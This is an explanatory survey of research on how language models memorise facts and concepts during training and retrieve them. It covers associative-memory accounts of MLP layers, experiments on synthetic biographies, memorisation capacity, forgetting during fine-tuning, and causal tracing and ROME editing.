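# How language models memorise concepts and facts in training and retrieve them selectively in context

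## What it means for a language model to store and retrieve a fact

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each word that could come next. When asked for the capital of France, it can answer "Paris" without a search tool or database, using only its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. These numbers aren't arranged like a database, with a row for France that someone could look up. Researchers who study factual recall ask how training stores such an association in the parameters, and how a prompt retrieves that association and not the millions of others.

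During pretraining, a language model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text from the tokens before it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) compares this to a game of Claude Shannon's in which a player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and is told the correct answer after each wrong guess. The training procedure has no explicit goal of learning facts, but many tokens are hard to predict without them. After "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", grammar narrows the options to something like a name, and the model needs a link between the book and Virginia Woolf to narrow them further.

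A language model has too few parameters to store all its training text word for word. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, about 37 tokens per parameter. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes training as lossy compression, in which the architecture, the training objective and the mix of data all affect what the model retains.

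### One prompt, layer by layer

The prompt "The capital of France is" has five tokens, each at its own position in the model. The model replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers, 512 of them in the original 2017 transformer) and combines it with information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in a small model such as GPT-2 small and 96 in the largest GPT-3. After each layer, the model has one vector at each position, called the hidden state. These hidden states form a grid with five columns and one row per layer. Each layer adds to the hidden state below it instead of overwriting it, so each column is a running sum, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025, transformer chapter) call the residual stream.

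Two kinds of component add to the hidden states. One is the attention head, which copies information from earlier positions to the current one. At "is", a head computes a query vector from the hidden state and compares it with a key vector at every position so far. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value vector the head adds to the hidden state at "is". Information flows only from left to right, so the column for "France" can use "The capital of" but not "is", while the last column can use the whole prompt.

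An MLP layer (also called a feedforward layer) processes each position independently. It multiplies the hidden state by one matrix, sets negative results to zero, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the hidden state. Any information it adds that was not already in the hidden state must come from those matrices, so researchers looked for stored facts there. After the last layer, the model compares the hidden state at "is" with a vector for each token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. If the model has retrieved the fact correctly, "Paris" has the highest probability.

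Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 small gets from a country to its capital. They used 225 prompts, made by combining 15 wordings of the question with 15 countries. After each layer, they applied the model's output step to the hidden state at the last position, a technique known as the logit lens. The country's name became noticeable at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10. Two attention heads, one in each of those layers, attended mostly to the country and copied it to the last position. A late MLP layer added a vector that moved the state from the country towards its capital, for example from "France" towards "Paris".

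Roughly, then, the attention heads carry information and the MLP layers convert it. The division is not strict, because the layer-9 head also encodes some capitals. When Lv and colleagues applied its weights to the vector for a country alone, capital cities appeared among the top tokens. Larger models also have an earlier stage. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the canonical picture as one in which information about the subject gathers at the subject's last token before attention retrieves the object.

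Northeastern University's course notes *Week 1* apply the logit lens to the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". The decoded prediction changes from layer to layer, from "thing" through "jazz" and "horn" to "trumpet". The notes caution that decoding a word from a hidden state doesn't prove that later layers use it.

### A sentence, a fact, a concept

A model that correctly answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France may have stored only a string of words. Zucchet and colleagues use this example to distinguish memorisation, which is remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France", from knowledge, which is knowing that Paris is France's capital. They define knowledge as stored information abstracted from the form in which the model encountered it, and still consider it a kind of memorisation, but of meanings. The practical test is to ask about a subject in wording that the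 training text never used for it.

*FictionalQA* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction under different names. Verbatim memorisation is reproducing training text exactly, and factual memorisation is reproducing its content in different words. A third kind, stylistic memorisation, is reproducing a text's formatting and favourite phrases with different content.

In nearly all of this research, a fact is an association between a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital and Paris. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes between encoding a fact and knowing it. A model has encoded a fact if it can complete the statement when given the original source text right up to the missing object, which is about the strongest hint possible. It knows the fact if it answers correctly across a range of equivalent questions, including ones that reverse the relation. A model can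 therefore encode a fact without knowing it. For the experiments, a fact counts as stored if it is encoded, meaning that some prompt can retrieve it from the weights, even if other prompts can't.

A concept is a category or property that the model represents internally and can apply to many inputs. For example, the concept "capital city" applies to Paris and Tokyo, but also to the capital of a newly invented fictional kingdom about which the model has stored no facts. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, contrasts the factual link from Michael Jordan to basketball with the conceptual link from bachelor to unmarried. Jordan could have taken up something else, whereas being unmarried is part of what a bachelor is.

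Models may use the same mechanism for facts and concepts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes both kinds of association to MLP layers, and Beckmann points out that the mechanism works equally well for false associations. Facts are convenient for controlled experiments because they have right answers that a program can score. But the evidence for concepts comes mostly from features, which are directions in the space of hidden states that track a property wherever it appears.

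### How a matrix can hold facts

The simplest account of storage is associative memory: pairs of vectors stored in a weight matrix, so that a key vector returns its paired value vector. Let the key k stand for a subject together with a relation (France, capital) and the value v for the object (Paris). Multiplying every entry of v by every entry of k gives a matrix, written v kᵀ. To store many facts, add up their matrices:

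W = Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ

To retrieve a fact, multiply W by its key. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, split what comes back into a signal and a noise term:

W kᵢ = vᵢ (kᵢᵀ kᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ (kⱼᵀ kᵢ)

The bracketed terms are dot products, which measure how closely two keys point in the same direction. For keys of length 1, the dot product is 1 for a key with itself and 0 for two perpendicular keys.

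W can also store two facts. Let the key for France's capital be (1, 0) and the key for Japan's be (0, 1), which are perpendicular. Let Paris be the vector (1, 1) and Tokyo (−1, 1). The sum W then has the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1). Multiplying W by France's key gives its first column, (1, 1), which is exactly the vector for Paris.

Suppose instead that training has left the two keys overlapping, with Japan's at (0.6, 0.8). It still has length one, but its dot product with the French key is now 0.6. The French key therefore returns Paris plus 0.6 of Tokyo, which is (0.4, 1.6). To get an answer, we score that result against each city's vector by dot product and convert the scores into probabilities, as a model does at its output. Paris still scores highest, but by a smaller margin than it would without the overlap. If a third key, (0.6, −0.8), also has Tokyo as its value, the French key returns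 Paris plus 1.2 of Tokyo, and Tokyo incorrectly scores highest.

| Stored facts | W returns for France | Score for Paris | Score for Tokyo | Probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, perpendicular keys | (1, 1) | 2.0 | 0.0 | 88% |
| Two, keys overlapping by 0.6 | (0.4, 1.6) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 69% |
| Three, two of them leaking Tokyo | (−0.2, 2.2) | 2.0 | 2.4 | 40% |

Overlap is unavoidable in practice because a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular keys. With random keys, Zhong and colleagues find that the ratio of noise to signal grows as N/d, where N is the number of stored pairs. A language model can still retrieve a fact without reproducing its value vector exactly, as long as the right token outscores the rest. When the values leaked from other pairs point in all directions, they add little to the score of any particular wrong token.

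Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove that with random vectors a d-by-d matrix can on these terms store close to d² associations, up to logarithmic factors. This capacity is proportional to the matrix's number of parameters, whereas strictly perpendicular keys would limit it to d associations. The proof assumes that no two keys share an answer. When keys do share one, as in the bottom row of the table, the leaks all point at Tokyo and don't cancel out.

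*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) showed that gradient descent, the usual training method, produces such a matrix as a weighted version of the same sum. An MLP layer resembles this memory, with a filter between its two matrices. The rows of the first matrix act as keys and the rows of the second as values, and the filter drops any key whose match with the hidden state is negative. Attention has the same form, but its keys and values come from the prompt and last only until the model has finished. In Zhong and colleagues' illustration, attention holds the name of someone the text has just introduced, and the MLP layers hold the name of a celebrity.

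It is less clear how literally this picture applies to a full-sized model. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, swapped the MLP block of a one-layer transformer for another block carrying different facts, and the transformer gave the new facts with no retraining. But they first had to alter the architecture so that the rest of the network couldn't bypass the MLP or store the facts itself, and an ordinary model has no such restrictions. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found that in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, retrieving a fact usually took several layers, often with gaps between them, and that most facts had at least one backup set of layers that could also retrieve them. The formula therefore describes a way of storing facts but doesn't show where a particular fact is stored.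 Under a rival idea, geometric memory, facts are stored in the arrangement of the learned vectors themselves, with related entities close together.

### Four routes to the same word

Recall is when a model produces a stored fact that isn't in the prompt, such as completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Recitation is when a model reproduces a training passage word for word, such as continuing "When in the Course of human events" with the text of the Declaration of Independence.

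Recombination joins several stored facts into an answer that no single training text stated. A common example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model can answer "Austin" by first identifying the state as Texas, which the prompt doesn't name.

A model can also guess, producing a plausible answer without having stored the fact. Zucchet and colleagues calculate the best accuracy a model could achieve by guessing. Their invented people each attended one of 200 universities, so a model that has learned the list of universities but nothing about individuals will name the right one about once in 200 tries. It will get the month of birth right once in 12. Nichani and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer goes through a guessing stage in training, when its answers depend on the relation but not on the subject.

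A model's answer does not show how the model produced it. Suppose a model completes "The capital of the country containing Lyon is" with "Paris". It may have retrieved the fact that Lyon is in France, and then the fact that the capital of France is Paris. It may have stored a direct link from Lyon to Paris, because the two names so often appear together. Or it may have stored little about Lyon and produced the best-known capital that fits a French-sounding name.

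*MicroLens* (2026) gives some evidence that a model may use the shortcut. With prompts of this kind, the small model Gemma-3-4B-it got 25 American items right and 30 of 51 from the rest of the world. Inside the model, the state became readable before its capital in 92% of the American items. In 77% of the world items, the capital became readable at the same layer as the country or earlier, which is what a memorised link from city to capital would produce. The model gave correct answers in both sets, so this difference can't be seen from the answers alone.

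Even word-for-word output does not prove that a model has memorised a text. For example, a model can continue a page of the seven times table without having stored that page. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore counts a string as memorised only once the model predicts it better than it could by learning from all the other strings alone.

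Researchers use three kinds of test to tell the routes apart, one of which is to control the training data. Zucchet and colleagues wrote biographies of fictional people, trained the model on 20 wordings of each attribute for each person and held back 5 others for testing, so the model could not answer a held-back wording correctly by reciting its training text. The drawback of this method is its small scale, since their standard model had only 44 million parameters.

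Another is to intervene on hidden states, usually by activation patching, which means running the model on one prompt, replacing some of its hidden states with those from a second prompt, and checking whether the answer changes. Hochman and colleagues did this with "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still outputs "German" after a layer's hidden states are replaced with those from the Gates prompt, that layer wasn't needed for the fact. This is the only one of the three that shows which internal steps the answer depends on, though backup routes can hide a step the model normally uses.

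The remaining test needs no access to the inside of the model. It systematically changes the prompt while keeping the fact fixed, by rewording the question, reversing the relation or adding a false statement. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts that contradicted what they had memorised, such as a wrong capital for a country. Rephrasing the question alone changed how often a model still gave its memorised answer by up to 80 percentage points. A result from a single wording may therefore depend more on that wording than on what the model has stored.

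## How facts are acquired: models trained on invented biographies

It is hard to tell exactly how often a fact appears in ordinary training data, or in what words. Researchers who want to observe how a model acquires facts therefore invent people, write biographies of them and train a small model only on these biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) introduced such a dataset in *Physics of Language Models*, and Zucchet and colleagues adapted it to measure a model's knowledge throughout training.

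Each person in the adapted dataset has a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current city. A program picks each attribute independently, so knowing one doesn't help predict another. Each biography consists of six sentences, such as "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai", in random order. The name and the type of attribute always come before the value, so predicting the value is like answering a question about that person. By default there are 64,000 people, and the 8-layer, 44-million-parameter model is trained on 128 biographies at each of 16,000 steps, or about 32 biographies per person.

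The test uses the five wordings held back for each person. The score is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct value. A model that guesses evenly from the lists of possible values has a loss of 7.6 bits (using base-2 logarithms) for one of 200 universities, 6.6 bits for one of 100 degree subjects, and about 9.8 bits on average over the six attributes. Zucchet and colleagues call this the no-knowledge baseline. A model can get below it only by learning something about particular people.

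### Three phases

The loss falls to the baseline very early in training, once the model has learned which cities and employers exist and which kind of value each sentence calls for, and then plateaus. During this plateau, the model does about as well as an ideal guesser and gets almost nobody's attributes right. The loss then drops below the baseline, and accuracy climbs as the model learns about individuals. The same pattern appeared in models of up to 400 million parameters, and in one that used recurrence instead of attention. The plateau also matches the guessing stage in Nichani and colleagues' proof.

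When the researchers varied the population from 4,000 to 256,000 people, the length of the plateau grew almost in proportion. This is statistically expected, because a model can't tell from a single biography of James Frida Zhu whether his birthplace, Shanghai, is fixed or was chosen at random for that biography. It needs further biographies of Zhu to learn that Shanghai goes with the name. If everyone appears equally often, doubling the population doubles the average wait between two biographies of the same person.

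The other possible explanation is that training has reached a saddle point, a region where the loss is almost flat and small changes to the parameters barely reduce it. Zucchet and colleagues take the near-proportional growth as support for the statistical explanation. But both could be true, and their next experiment also found a bottleneck inside the model.

### What forms during the plateau

Recall depends on attention heads that carry information about the subject to the position where the model predicts the answer. When the model gives "Shanghai" too little probability during training, the training algorithm traces the error back through the same attention links to calculate how to change the parameters. If the position before "Shanghai" attends mostly to "is a native of", most of the correction goes to those words, which also appear with hundreds of other cities, and little of it reaches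 the person's name.

Zucchet and colleagues tested whether this holds learning back with a method they call attention patching. They trained a reference model and saved copies of it at several stages. They then trained a new model from the same initial parameters, but at every layer they replaced its attention pattern with the one a saved copy produced for the same text. The new model still had to learn everything else.

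The new model had no plateau when it used attention patterns from after the reference model's plateau. Patterns from late in the plateau helped more than patterns from early in it. But the earliest patterns, from steps 500 and 1,000, were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage the reference model attended mainly to the words that indicate the type of attribute, which is enough to guess from the right list but not to distinguish one person from another. Its attention to the name then grew throughout the plateau.

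Because the experiment changes only the attention patterns, it is good evidence that their formation determines how quickly the model learns facts. It is weaker evidence about which heads matter, because the growth in attention to names is a correlation, and a head can attend to a name without passing on useful information.

*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) also reports a plateau on biographies, and explains it by the order in which a model learns tokens. By the plateau, the model has finished learning the template tokens (the stock wording around the facts), but its knowledge of the subject tokens has barely changed. It therefore gives similar answers to any one template, whoever the subject is. A correct answer requires the model to have learned all the necessary tokens, so accuracy can stay flat while partial knowledge builds up,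 and then rise sharply.

### Famous and obscure people

Real text mentions some people far more often than others. To imitate this, Zucchet and colleagues made the i-th person appear with probability proportional to i^−α. At α = 0, everyone appears equally often. At α = 0.7, the first person appears about five times as often as the tenth.

The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the size of the population, probably because the most frequent people recur soon enough for the model to form its attention patterns, which then work for everyone else. After the plateau, uneven data becomes a drawback, because the rarest people take longest to learn and now appear even less often. Uneven data is therefore most useful when the plateau would otherwise take up much of the training, as it does with a large population or a short run.

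Changing the mix during training avoids most of this trade-off. In a "warm-up" schedule, the model trains first on a subset of the people and then on everyone equally. With 128,000 people, this gave 94.92% accuracy. To check that the benefit didn't come just from having fewer people to learn, the researchers trained another model on only 83,000 people. It got 97.72% of their attributes right, or 63.26% when scored over all 128,000. The researchers describe the result as preliminary and specific to this task.

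The data mix can also change which phases occur. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), small models trained on natural text mixed with synthetic examples learned to compare countries by properties such as area. With the right balance, they relied first on how often each country appeared, then on position, before learning the correct method. When synthetic examples made up 1% of the data, the position phase disappeared. The frequency phase peaked at step 200 whatever the proportion of synthetic examples, but it was weaker when countries appeared at more similar rates. Comparing two countries is a different task from recalling one fact, so this result supports only the general point that data statistics affect which shortcuts a model learns first.

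### Confident errors about strangers

Zucchet and colleagues also tested their model on 16,000 invented people who never appeared in training. Its loss on these people rose above the baseline at about the same time as it began to learn about the people in its training data. Ideally, the model would have gone back to guessing from the lists, which would have kept its loss at the baseline.

A loss above the baseline means that the model is confident in wrong answers. Suppose it gives 60% probability to one university and divides the rest equally among the other 199. For a person whose biography was not in the training data, that university is right only once in 200 times, and the average loss is 8.9 bits. Giving all 200 universities equal probability would result in the baseline loss of 7.6 bits.

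The associative-memory formula may explain why these errors appear as the model gains knowledge. A key that the weight matrix has never stored still returns a mixture of the values whose keys overlap with it. The invented people share first names and surnames, so some overlap between their keys is likely. Zucchet and colleagues conjecture that adding more people would crowd the keys together and make it harder for the model to tell people it has learned from people it has never seen. In their experiments, the model was still less confident about unfamiliar people than familiar ones, so its confidence partly indicates whether it has stored a fact.

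### How new facts damage old ones

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on biographies of new people, its performance on the original people fell sharply within roughly the first hundred training steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people worsened the damage. Mixing in some of the old biographies reduced how much the model had forgotten by the end, but didn't prevent the initial drop.

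Fine-tuning on people who had appeared only rarely in the model's earlier training data caused no such collapse. In one test, it raised accuracy on 120,000 such people from about 50% to nearly 70%. The collapse therefore comes from training on new names. This is partly because the model starts with a confident wrong answer for each new person, and the many training steps needed to undo those answers also alter weights that store old facts.

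The attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, which suggests that the model loses old facts in its MLP layers. A tiny network with a single MLP layer and no attention behaved in much the same way when it learned 8,192 key-value pairs and then some new ones. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the new associations corrupt the old ones in the MLP layers.

However, a sudden fall in accuracy can overstate how much a model has forgotten, because some of the facts may still be stored in its weights. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), a transformer learned facts about two groups of people, A and B, and was then trained on new people whose biographies overlapped with the old ones in one of two ways. In one case, recall of both groups declined slowly and steadily. In the other, recall of B barely changed, while recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts,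 partly returned as it learned them, and then slowly declined again. Group A never reappeared in training, so the facts that came back must have survived in the weights. Zucchet and colleagues had also seen old facts partly recover without being repeated in training.

### Why one wording may not be enough

The biographies above varied in wording and order because Allen-Zhu and Li had found that a model could memorise unvaried biographies and still fail to answer most questions about them. Their basic dataset had one six-sentence biography for each of 100,000 people, with the sentences always in the same order. A model with 124 million parameters memorised these texts almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", but it answered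 only 9.7% of the same questions about the other half correctly.

More varied biographies made a large difference:

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five different wordings, in a fixed order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five different wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

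To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict each attribute from the model's hidden states at different points in a biography. In the model that had seen one biography per person, the probe predicted the employer correctly only about 2% of the time until the position just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In the model that had seen five varied, shuffled biographies per person, the probe was nearly perfect from the earliest position tested, before the text had stated any attribute.

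The first model had in effect learned that someone with this name, born on this date, in this city, who went to this university, works at Meta. A question supplies only the name, not the other details. The exception was the date of birth, which always came straight after the name. The model got it right 33% of the time. In the terms used earlier, the model had encoded these facts without knowing them. Making the model bigger didn't help, even with 682 million parameters and 1,350 passes through the data.

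Models can also learn to answer questions about people without seeing varied biographies of each one. When Allen-Zhu and Li included questions about half of the people in pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. Giving varied biographies to only some people, whom they call celebrities, also improved answers about everyone else. Both findings suggest that a model can learn to associate attributes with names from some people's data and apply this to others.

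Variety also slows learning, as Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) found in a much simpler setting in *Facts in Stats*. They inserted 100 pairs of tokens, standing for facts, into random text from 10 templates. They varied how many templates each pair appeared in, while keeping its total number of appearances roughly constant. Every model eventually recalled the pairs in the templates where it had seen them. In new templates, models could fail to recall pairs that had appeared in only one or two templates, however long they trained, although this problem nearly disappeared if facts were always at the same positions. Models learned more slowly when pairs appeared in more templates. An intermediate number of templates worked best after 3,000 steps, but the most varied data had caught up by 16,000 steps.

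Behnia and colleagues also used attention patching, but their result was less decisive than that of Zucchet and colleagues. When they gave a model trained on unvaried data the attention patterns of a model trained on varied data, it learned where facts belonged in a text but not which fact to produce. Recall improved only when they also transferred the output layer, which turns hidden states into token scores. Attention patterns may therefore limit how quickly a model learns facts when the data is varied enough, but may not be the only obstacle when it isn't.

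### How much fits in a parameter

A fixed number of parameters can hold only so many facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, estimated the limit by training models on biographies of up to 20 million people. They counted only the information in names and attributes, and ignored the wording around them. With both losses in bits, their measure is:

R = N × [(log₂ N₀ − name loss) + (log₂ S₀ − attribute loss)] / P

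Here N is the number of people and P is the number of parameters. N₀ is the number of possible names, and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes. One person's attributes therefore contain log₂ S₀ bits of information, or about 47.6 bits. Each bracket subtracts the uncertainty that remains after training from the uncertainty at the start.

Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and models trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could store the facts about nearly 4 million of the invented people. Fine-tuned models could also use these facts to answer questions, so the figure measures usable facts and not just recited text.

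Removing every MLP layer barely changed capacity per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but reduced it by a factor of more than 1.5 when each fact appeared 100 times. Attention layers can therefore store facts too, given enough repetition, which counts against the view that only MLP layers store them. When useless text made up seven eighths of the training tokens, capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

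Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, asked a different question and got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704. They measured memorisation as how many bits shorter than 704 a string's code could be made using the trained model. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so any saving must come from memorisation. As the dataset grew, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at that figure.

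*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same approach to examples with random labels and found only 0.785 bits per parameter. Capacity per parameter therefore depends on the data and the training setup.

| Study | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Names and attributes, each met 1,000 times | About 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Names and attributes, each met 100 times | About 1 |
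| Morris and colleagues | Every token of random strings | About 3.6 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | About 0.785 |

The attributes of the 64,000 people in Zucchet and colleagues' dataset come to less than 4 million bits, under a tenth of a bit per parameter. On any of these estimates, their model had plenty of room for them, so lack of space can't explain its plateau. Large models trained on real text, by contrast, are given far more data than they can memorise. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With larger datasets, they retained less about each passage and became better at predicting text they hadn't seen. One explanation is that a model that can't store every passage separately has to store what the passages have in common.

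### Learning and forgetting on Wikipedia

In natural text, facts differ in frequency, wording and relation at the same time. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) labelled the people, places and other entities in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team", and trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on the text. The labels made it possible to count the passages that mention both a fact's subject and its answer. This count predicted accuracy better than the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page did.

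They tested the largest model every 20,000 steps and counted a fact as forgotten if the model answered correctly at one test and wrongly at the next. Frequent facts were easier to learn, but the model still forgot 5.2% of those that appeared in more than 1,000 passages. It learned 8% of the facts that appeared in only 1 to 10 passages. Given the recoveries in the biography experiments, some of the forgotten facts may still have been in the weights.

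The model also learned different relations at different times. It learned most about which country something belongs to between steps 80,000 and 100,000, and most about religion between 60,000 and 80,000. It learned the most facts overall in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) was at its lowest. There is no sign of a plateau shared by all facts, but tests this far apart could easily miss a short plateau for a single relation.

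Larger models did better than smaller ones on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but hardly better on rarer facts. This fits the capacity results, in which a parameter stored less when facts appeared less often. Gottesman and colleagues also found that, among the most frequent facts, those the model answered correctly had a higher proportion of passages that named both entities instead of using pronouns or descriptions. This is a correlation, but Allen-Zhu and Li had found in a controlled test that replacing pronouns with a person's full name made facts easier to extract. Frequent pairings of a fact's two entities also made the fact harder to override with a false statement in the prompt.

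### From word fragments to concepts

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) tracked features to study concepts, because concepts have no list of right answers to count. The researchers took hidden states from the middle layer of a model at two or three stages of training. A small additional network, called a crosscoder, learned to rebuild all the hidden states from one shared list of 16,384 features, using only a few at a time. Because the list is shared, the researchers could follow the same feature from one stage to another.

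They then estimated how much each feature helped the model choose the correct verb form for a subject, as in "the keys are" rather than "the keys is". They divided each feature's effect at each stage of training by the sum of its effects at all stages, which shows when the feature mattered most.

In Pythia, an open model with 1 billion parameters, accuracy on this task rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. After 1 billion tokens, many of the important features still detected particular words or fragments, such as "-ans" in "vans". By 4 billion, the model had a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students" and "bloggers". Of this feature's total effect across the three checkpoints, 2% was at 1 billion tokens, 68% at 4 billion and 30% at 286 billion. Accuracy barely changed after 4 billion tokens, but the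 model kept changing internally, as in the biography experiments. Features for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", became important during this later period.

In BLOOM, a multilingual model, many early features worked in only one language, and later ones more often worked across several. One feature responded to words for a boss in several languages, including "chief", "jefe" and "chefe". By the end of training, languages written in the Latin script shared many of their most important features. Hindi shared few with the others, mostly ones that detected punctuation or brackets.

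Bayazit and colleagues labelled the features by reading the passages that activated them most strongly, which involves some judgement. They estimated each feature's effect from gradients instead of removing the feature. Most of the features are grammatical because the task was verb agreement. It is not yet known whether a concept such as "capital city" develops in the same way.

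## Tracing one fact through a model, and how a date changes the answer

A model learns many facts about a well-known subject in training, but completing a prompt usually requires only one of them. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes in three steps how the model selects that fact, and much later work starts from this account. One of the paper's examples is "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple".

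In the early layers, the model adds information about Beats Music to the hidden state at the subject's last token, "Music", a step called enrichment. Because information flows only from left to right, the state at "Music" can't depend on "is owned by", so it has to include many attributes that might be needed later. Next, information about the relation moves from "is owned by" to the final position. In the upper layers, attention heads at the final position use the relation information to extract "Apple" from the state at "Music".

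The evidence comes from two kinds of intervention. Activation patching swaps hidden states between runs to show where information about the answer is located. Attention knockout blocks attention between chosen positions to show when that information moves.

### Where the subject's attributes come from

The idea that MLP layers supply the attributes is older than the three-step account. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, studied which texts activate the keys in MLP layers. They picked 160 keys at random from a 16-layer model and found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every key. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial, such as ending in the word "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16, more patterns concerned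 meaning, such as being about television programmes. Patterns like these are closer to concepts than to facts.

A single key and its value rarely determine what a layer predicts. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 keys. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value, so the output was a blend of values. The study did not establish whether the model needs these memories to produce a particular fact.

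Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested this with a form of activation patching called causal tracing, which takes three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers save all its hidden states. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one hidden state from the first run. The effect of that state is:

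effect = P(Seattle | noise, one state restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the state at the subject's last token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the output of MLP layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

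If a middle MLP layer works as an associative memory, changing one of its matrices should be enough to replace a fact. Meng and colleagues built an editing method, ROME, on this idea. Let k be the subject's key in the chosen layer, and v a value vector that makes the model give the new answer. ROME changes the matrix W to:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C describes how keys are distributed in ordinary text, and including it limits the damage to other facts. In the earlier example with perpendicular keys for France and Japan, C has no effect. Making Tokyo the capital of France requires Λ to be Tokyo minus Paris, or (−1, 1) − (1, 1) = (−2, 0). The rows of W change from (1, −1) and (1, 1) to (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The key for France now returns the first column, (−1, 1), which is Tokyo. The key for Japan still returns the second column, which hasn't changed.

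On a standard test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time after a ROME edit, up from 22.2% before. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers store facts and retrieve them at the subject's last token. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact.

### From the subject to the answer

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to find when information passes from one position to another, which causal tracing doesn't show. They set the attention score between two positions to minus infinity before the model converts scores into weights, so the weight becomes zero and nothing can pass directly between the two. They did this in several adjacent layers at once (nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters), because otherwise the information could cross in a neighbouring layer.

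The experiment used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model already completed correctly. In the middle and upper layers, stopping the final position from attending to the subject reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Stopping it from attending to the other words, which express the relation, reduced the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the final position before the information about the subject does.

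Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the subject's state to find out what it contained, then measured the proportion of the top 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, ignoring common words. For "Iron Man", the tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". This proportion rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing the output of early MLP layers at the subject's position cut it by about 88% on average, while zeroing the output of attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

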